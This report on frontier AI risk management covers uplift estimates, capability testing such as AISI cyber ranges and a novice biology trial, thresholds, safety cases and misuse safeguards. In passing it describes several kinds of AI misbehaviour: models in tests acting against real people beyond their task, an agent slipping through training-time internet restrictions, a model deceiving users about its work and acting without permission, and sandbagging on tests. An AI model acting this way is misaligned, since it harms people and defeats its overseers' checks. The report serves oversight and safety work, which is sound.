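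They also left out safeguards, assuming that every attacker has full access to the model's dangerous abilities. They could add a fifth factor for the chance of getting that access, like the 20% of groups that escape the safeguards in the fraud example. They chose not to because users could still get past frontier models' restrictions through prompting. A wholly new type of attack has no past attempts, so multiplying the baseline by any amount of uplift still gives zero, and an analyst has to estimate the new level directly.

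Adaptation is a smaller problem for the method than the lack of base rates, because a developer can run the formula several times with different reactions and see which ones affect the estimate most. In the fraud example, a shift towards larger companies matters more than a few extra attempts, so the developer knows to watch for that shift after release and can revise the estimate if it appears in usage data.

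## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures how well a model, or a person using it, does one or more of the tasks in a threat profile. Testers usually look for a harmless substitute that requires the same skill instead of using the harmful task itself. For example, they should not make a dangerous virus to find out whether a model can explain how to make one.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts these substitutes by how closely they match the misuse. An authorised break-in on a real computer system is nearly the same task as a criminal one. Making a benign virus is a safe stand-in for making a dangerous one with similar properties. Testers can also use a single hard step in the misuse, a legitimate task that requires similar skills, or a task that is clearly easier than the misuse. The looser the match, the less a high score shows about whether the model could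 carry out the misuse, but a low score can still be evidence that it couldn't. A model that can't spot a security flaw in a few lines of code probably can't find one in a large program. In biology, the institute considers easy tests to be of limited use, because leading models often match human experts on them.

For the payment-fraud profile, a tester could have the model research an invented company and then correspond with a volunteer playing its accounts clerk, but this would not test the bank-account step.

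### From question sets to trials with people

Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so the institute suggests starting with automated tests and using more precise methods only if the results are worrying or unclear.

The cheapest tests are sets of hundreds or thousands of questions that a computer can mark. They show whether a model has relevant knowledge and how it compares with other models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review of twelve company frameworks by the research non-profit METR, the Emirati company G42 relies heavily on comparing models' scores. If its model scores lower on public tests than an outside model that is definitely below a capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below the threshold. This presumption is only as reliable as the public tests are at measuring the dangerous ability. A model may also get a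 multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options, without knowing the answer, or may have seen the questions in training.

Tasks written by experts come closer to real use. A virologist might ask the model for a laboratory protocol and grade it for accuracy, completeness and feasibility. Experts can also pose as malicious users and question the model freely. They can judge whether an answer would work for a skilled person, but not whether a beginner could follow it or would notice a mistake in it. Developers sometimes use another AI model to grade the answers, which is faster but adds errors.

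Testers can have a model act in a simulated environment and score what it achieves. Much of the recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One of its "cyber ranges", The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These runs show that a model can link many steps without help, but not whether it could do so while a security team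 was trying to stop it.

Uplift trials compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. Some cover only planning or computer work, and others take place in a laboratory. They are the only tests here that measure how well a person and a model work together, so the institute considers them generally more reliable evidence about real-world ability than expert assessment. They also cost the most, take weeks or months, and need enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. The institute advises examining the best performers closely, because an average can hide a few people who gain a great deal, and they may be dangerous even if most gain little.

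### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it could for a determined misuser. A model may refuse a request, give up early or lack a tool it needs, so a test can understate its ability. Testers therefore use a version that rarely refuses, improve the prompts, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the kind of task being tested. They also connect it to search engines or specialist software and add scaffolding, software that lets it plan and carry out a long series of actions. In pilot studies by the American and British institutes, models did better on DNA and protein tasks once they could run code and use biology software.

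The limit on how much text a model can process during a test can change the result. In its narrower cyber tests, AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, which keeps results comparable from year to year. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within this limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who kept to the limit would have underestimated what an attacker could do with the model by paying for more computing time.

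Attackers can also try again. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, five tries give an 83% chance of at least one success. A developer that reports only the average success rate per attempt therefore understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

Seven of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared include a commitment on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. OpenAI says it tests with the strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and that it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Microsoft scales its effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The EU code calls for methods that are at least state of the art. Anthropic's policy set a minimum of basic fine-tuning. None of the commitments METR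 quotes sets a budget in hours or money, so two companies could both meet their commitments while doing very different amounts of work.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to leave what it calls a margin of safety when they interpret a test result if a real attacker could spend more than the testers did. Testing a model with its refusals removed shows what the model can do, but developers need separate tests of the safeguards to learn how much of that a customer could reach.

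### When the frameworks require tests

A developer that tests only just before release may learn too late that it should have guarded the weights more closely during training, and if it stops testing at release, it will miss later improvements. For example, the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

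Like the U.S. institute's draft, nine of the twelve company frameworks address the timing of tests. The table lists the company rules in force when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025, along with the EU code's rules.

| Policy | What calls for a test |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full testing once a model is well ahead of the last one fully tested (four times the "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as computing power), or after six months of accumulated improvements |
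| OpenAI | Any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, including some agents for internal use only, new fine-tuning access and release of the weights |
| Google DeepMind | First external release, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Microsoft | During and after pre-training (the first phase of training), before deployment, then at least every six months |
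| Amazon | During training, before deployment and before major updates |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |
| EU code | Lighter tests at chosen trigger points; a full assessment before release, when the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and at least every six months for a company's most capable models |

Testing on a fixed schedule helps catch capability gains that developers cannot measure well. Anthropic said it chose a six-month interval because it could not precisely estimate how much fine-tuning and better elicitation add. Performance-based triggers prompt testing sooner, but the developer must first notice the improvement, usually through inexpensive automated tests. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier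 model. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most public uplift studies have tested planning or the search for information. The few that involved laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. The largest so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models help beginners do the practical work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

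The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

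The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

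Before the trial began, the researchers registered the number of people who completed the core sequence of cells, DNA and virus as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped with smaller tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

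Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after seeing the data. They estimated that a model's help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step would not give the effect on a longer chain of tasks. For the core sequence as a whole, the same analysis gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

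The benefit may have been small partly because the models made mistakes. In the chat logs, they gave usable instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

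### What a null result permits

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which corresponds to a completion rate of under 2% to about 17% in the group with models.

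Even so, 17% is far below 40%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to do this work in eight weeks, and did not have the large effect the researchers had planned for. It does not show that the models gave no help.

Applying the result to a model from late 2026 would be a bigger mistake. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of worst-case risk, and note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, the step where their participants got stuck. The trial also did not test trained scientists, teams, or anyone with more than eight weeks. In other respects, the participants faced fewer obstacles than a real attacker would, because they were given a laboratory and materials.

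A developer can still use an old null result by comparing a new model with the mid-2025 models from the trial. If the new model does no better on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the trial gives some reason to expect a similarly modest effect. If it does much better, the developer needs new evidence, and probably a new trial.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on the model trying to do well. A model that recognised a test could do badly on purpose (sandbagging) or behave more carefully than it would with a customer. Under the EU code, signatories are to minimise the risk of such deception during evaluations. According to METR, some company frameworks also cover models that appear to share their developer's aims when observed but secretly pursue others.

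A model could tell from many clues that a cyber range is a test. The company is fictional, nobody works there, and the instructions name the target. AISI's April and May reports on Mythos Preview include scores, attempts and token budgets, but no check on whether the model thought the ranges were tests.

Sandbagging can only lower a score. A model can't fake a completed attack, so Mythos Preview's successes count whether or not it knew that the network was a simulation. Failures need more scrutiny. When the earlier version failed Cooling Tower, AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office network, before reaching the industrial equipment. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Checking where a model failed can also help with suspected sandbagging, because a model that fails an easy step after managing harder ones should be investigated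 further. Fine-tuning helps too, because if a little extra training suddenly raises the score, the model may already have had the ability.

When a model can recognise that it is being tested, the problem is worse for tests of how it behaves than for tests of what it can do. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour in use only if the model would act the same way in both.

### Tests that models have outgrown

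A test stops being informative once every strong model passes it. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded at the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite, even with the token limit. Only six of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. AISI could tell that both models had beaten its earlier trend, in which the length of task a model could handle doubled every 4.7 months, but not by how much.

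AISI responded with harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, puts the totals at 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

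So the range went from impossible to routine between one generation of models and the next. It clearly separates Sol from the two Astra models, but both Astra models have a perfect score, so their success rates can't separate them from each other or show how much harder a network they could break into. Their costs still differ. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

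Tests that have become too easy for new models also undermine the practice of starting with cheap tests. A developer uses an easy test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule out that ability, and each release needs slower and more expensive methods.

### From a test score to real harm

In biology, test scores have probably made models look more useful to beginners than they are. The models in the Boston trial came from families that did well on virology and laboratory questions, but the people using them were no more likely to complete the core sequence. Experts write those questions in technical language, and beginners, unlike experts, often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

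The cyber results are harder to interpret because the test may have overstated the models' abilities in some ways and understated them in others. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security also notes that AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and that a configuration error gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. All of this made the attack easier. But better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, and AISI describes them as a floor on what the models can do.

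Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, who said that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

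More realistic tests have their own dangers. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the models used that access to act against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. That protects outsiders, but the result can't show what the models would do with tools and information from the web.

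Sceptics also argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as a forecast of disaster. It is much weaker as evidence of safety, because the public version has safeguards that testers remove, criminals need time to adopt new tools, and serious harm can fall well short of catastrophe. By December, The Jakarta Post was reporting separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Those attacks don't settle the matter, because nobody has shown how much the AI added to what the attackers could already do.

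The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends checking test results, as well as forecasts, against real use of similar models. Biological attacks are too rare for this check to be very informative, but cybercrime is frequent enough for developers to learn from the comparison if they and the victims record which tools the attackers used.

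## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once a developer has its test results, it has to choose whether to keep training the model, release it, add safeguards first or stop. The choice depends on both the results and how much harm the developer is willing to risk. Some researchers want developers to state a limit on the harm itself. Most companies instead name a level of dangerous ability and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

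### Risk tolerance and paired indicators

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask developers to start by stating a risk tolerance, a level of risk they undertake not to exceed. Preferably, this is expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can instead describe a harmful event and set a maximum probability for it. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

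Aviation has had such a limit for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit for AI too, because a company that sets its own is deciding how much risk other people will bear. When they wrote in February 2025, no AI developer had stated a tolerance in this form, and outsiders could only guess each company's tolerance from its safeguards.

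No test measures yearly harm directly, so the developer translates its tolerance into pairs of indicators. Each pair has a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get around a model's restrictions. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. If it doesn't, the developer pauses development until it does.

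In their fictional example, a score of 60% on Cybench, one of the hacking tests in SaferAI's cyber study, triggers "security level 3", a standard of protection against theft of the model's weights. Together, the score threshold and the security level should keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The example leaves out the steps in between, so the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose experts judge that if criminals stole a model with this score, there would be a 20% chance of such damage within a year. The yearly chance of theft then has to stay below 5%, because 5% × 20% = 1%. If security tests suggest that level 3 keeps the yearly chance of theft to 4%, the risk is 0.8% and the developer can go ahead.

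| Hacking score (invented example) | Chance of $500m damage after a theft | Chance of theft must stay below | Yearly risk if the chance of theft is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 40% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

At a score of 80%, the same security is no longer enough. Setting any two of the tolerance, the danger and the safeguards determines the third. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so in practice the main thing developers can vary is how capable the model is. A developer that can't get the chance of theft below 4% would have to stop at the score where a theft has a 25% chance of causing the damage.

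Any harm from customers misusing the model also counts toward the 1% tolerance. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among risks. If misuse by customers takes up half of it, the chance of theft has to stay below 2.5% even for a model that scores 60%.

A developer can do most of this work before training starts, when it is not under pressure to meet a launch date. It can model the risks, set the tolerance, choose the pairs and forecast which levels the new model will reach. The work left for later is mainly measurement and open-ended testing.

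The weak point is the experts' estimate of 20%. If the true figure were 50%, the risk would be 2%, twice the tolerance, even though both indicators looked fine. An error of that size is quite possible, since SaferAI's later estimates of ransomware damage spanned a factor of about 200. Campos and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to quantify the link between capabilities and risk.

### The thresholds companies use

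Most companies avoid the problem by setting capability thresholds without stating a probability of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

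| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
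| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires a model at the High level to have strong protection against theft during development and, for biological and cyber risks, safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must halt further development.

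Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a safety report on those models, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Another assessor could reasonably have judged that it had.

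The EU code is similar but requires an explicit decision on acceptance. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, normally by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It compares the model with the tiers, leaves a margin for error, and decides whether each risk, and the risk overall, is acceptable. If not, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again. The signatory chooses the tiers and has to justify them, and the code doesn't set a numerical limit on harm.

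### What a capability threshold leaves out

Testers can measure a model's capabilities before release, for example by recording whether it breaks into a simulated network, and another team can repeat the test. They can't observe the probability that someone will use the model to do $500 million of damage next year, which also depends on the attackers and the defences they meet. For events as rare as biological attacks, a capability threshold may be the only kind of threshold a developer can apply with any confidence.

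A capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk the developer accepts. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure. Two companies could use identical thresholds and accept remaining risks that differ tenfold without outsiders being able to tell. A threshold is also the same for a model with a thousand vetted users and one with a hundred million, and it doesn't change when criminals get better at using AI. Campos and colleagues propose that developers also track outside signs, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime.

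OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the current version sets stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, welcomed the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objected that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

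The first version, from OpenAI (2023), based the decision on a score for the risk left after safeguards. The company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. This addressed remaining risk more directly, although the score also depended on judgement.

The two approaches are compatible. Campos and colleagues also use capability thresholds, because they expect capability to be the most important risk indicator. They add a stated limit on harm, which lets outsiders ask whether a threshold is in the right place. Even a rough limit, such as a range spanning a factor of ten, would allow that.

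### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rule in the summer of 2026. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the cyber threshold. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model had reached it and described the safeguards OpenAI considered necessary at that level. The company began releasing the model two days later.

The threshold did change OpenAI's behavior. In August it slowed its work and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. But the April 2025 framework had left the Critical standard blank, so OpenAI had to write it when a model was already close to needing it. A company in that position knows what its safeguards can do and how much a delay will cost, and both may influence the standard it sets. Campos and colleagues advise setting the pairs during planning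 to avoid this.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but the new version does not appear to have come out by early December. Version 2, of 15 April 2025, therefore seems to remain in force, alongside the governance framework of May 2026 and the separate training guidelines that OpenAI published in September.

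### Safety cases

As models become more capable, developers can no longer rely on the simplest argument for releasing them, that they aren't able to do serious harm. Developers then need evidence that a capable model won't do harm where they plan to use it. A safety case is one way to organise that evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build as well as to release.

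A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. A developer might claim that during a training run, the model will not reach any computer outside its test environment. It might argue that the environment has no route to the internet and that, if the model found one anyway, a monitor would stop the run in time. The evidence could include records of security staff trying to break out, the share of staged escapes that the monitor caught, and the time it took to stop the run.

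A safety case fails if it overlooks a way the model could cause harm. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. A case that assumed those restrictions were complete would have been wrong, however carefully its writers had tested the monitor. The evidence can also come from the wrong model, for example if staff tested the environment with an earlier, weaker checkpoint. Even a sound case can stop being valid when someone connects a new tool.

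Layers of protection can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the environment fails to contain the model in one run in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. If a single software flaw can disable both, the chance could be close to one in 100. A case that multiplies the two figures without showing that the failures are independent could understate the risk nearly a hundredfold.

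Company policies contained parts of this idea before 2026. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

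卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI wants to check these documents. A second team member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might undermine the case, OpenAI is to pause every run that depends on that case.

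The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the reliance on lists of risks, since a list can't include a danger nobody has thought of. He also wants OpenAI to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it.

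OpenAI appears to have moved quickly from there. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported in November that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, adds a safety review before each stage. Six weeks before the first of these announcements, OpenAI had called such safety cases aspirational. The company may have done the work since then, or it may be approving documents much lighter than the ones it described in September. Outsiders would have to read some of the approved cases to know.

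David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that better paperwork is enough. He resigned and argued in an October essay that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he believes that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that laboratories need redundant protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

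### Anthropic drops its unconditional pause

Every method described so far can end in a decision to stop developing or deploying the model. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. An early edition of METR's comparison of company policies found that all three policies it covered set conditions for halting development and deployment.

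Anthropic had made one of the firmest commitments, pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. It is still the basis of Anthropic's policy, though the company may have made smaller revisions since.

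Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument has some merit, particularly when rivals are only a few months behind. A strict pledge also gives a company an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

The objection is that the new condition removes the pledge when it matters most. If three companies adopted the same rule and their models were about equally capable, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to stop, however dangerous the models were. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. Seoul signatories can revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, so Anthropic may have followed the procedure while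 giving up much of what it promised.

OpenAI's framework has had a related exception since April 2025. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Even so, a company could use such an exception to justify relaxing its requirements because a competitor had failed to apply adequate safeguards.

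### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and was not always truthful with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

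This is the clearest public case of a developer withholding a frontier model because of its own safety tests, but it is weaker evidence that companies will keep the Seoul promise. OpenAI said it withheld the model because of bad behaviour, which its capability thresholds don't measure, and it has not said that the model's risk exceeded a stated limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI also planned to continue training from the same base model, so it gave up only one release. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

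The decision probably sacrificed less than it seemed to, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers already had a recent model. It would be a harder test if a model failed the same checks but was far better than anything competitors sold. Still, thezvi considered the decision good news overall and suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up.

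### Shared thresholds

That kind of restraint depends on each company trusting the others to do the same. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that slows its own progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common capability thresholds for all developers. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a threshold. At the first one, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. A company that took more precautions would then lose less ground to its rivals.

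OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate and models are unlikely to reach its limit, but it measures harm less directly than a hacking test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

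## Safeguards against misuse before release

Under most company frameworks, a developer may release a model that has reached a capability threshold if its safeguards are strong enough. Someone who wants to misuse a model running on the developer's servers first needs an account with access to it. The model may then refuse the request, and separate software may block the request or the answer. A thief who copies the weights avoids all these obstacles, so the developer has to protect the weights as well.

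### Access limits and identity checks

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers limit a model, or only its riskiest features, to users who are less likely to misuse it and to settings that are easier to monitor. A developer might ask customers to prove who they are, where they work and why they need the model. This keeps out people with no plausible reason for access, and it may deter others who don't want to be identified.

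Much of the burden of vetting falls on honest users. A small security firm or an independent researcher may have to wait for a tool that a large competitor already has. Vetting also misses some misuse, because an employee of an approved company can abuse the model and a criminal can take over an approved account. So the developer still has to monitor approved accounts after release.

The risk of misuse also depends on the kind of access customers have. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The American institute warns that this can make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that such services may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A developer can approve a customer to use a model but not to retrain it.

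### One model released under two names

Staged access means giving a model to a small group first and widening the group as evidence comes in, or giving different groups different versions. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block answers in high-risk areas (Quartz, 2026), while separately vetted organisations could use Mythos 5 with some of those limits removed. Anthropic did the same with their successors, which the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes as one model, with classifiers added to Fable.

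According to another review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, three subjects trigger Fable 5's classifiers: biology, cybersecurity and frontier model development. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, handles it instead. A security engineer whose harmless request is flagged by mistake therefore still gets an answer, while a criminal gets at most the help Opus 4.8 can provide. If the classifiers miss a criminal's request, the full model responds, and Anthropic thinks that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The safety of the public release therefore depends heavily on how often the classifiers miss harmful requests.

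Anthropic originally planned to hide one safeguard. In a narrow set of cases involving frontier model development, the safeguard would have altered requests and steered the model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic dropped this plan within 48 hours of a strong public reaction, and users can now see every switch to Opus 4.8. Hidden safeguards may give attackers less to learn from, but honest customers then can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or a deliberate restriction.

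Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work. The classifiers block harmless work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those on Anthropic's Opus 5 model.

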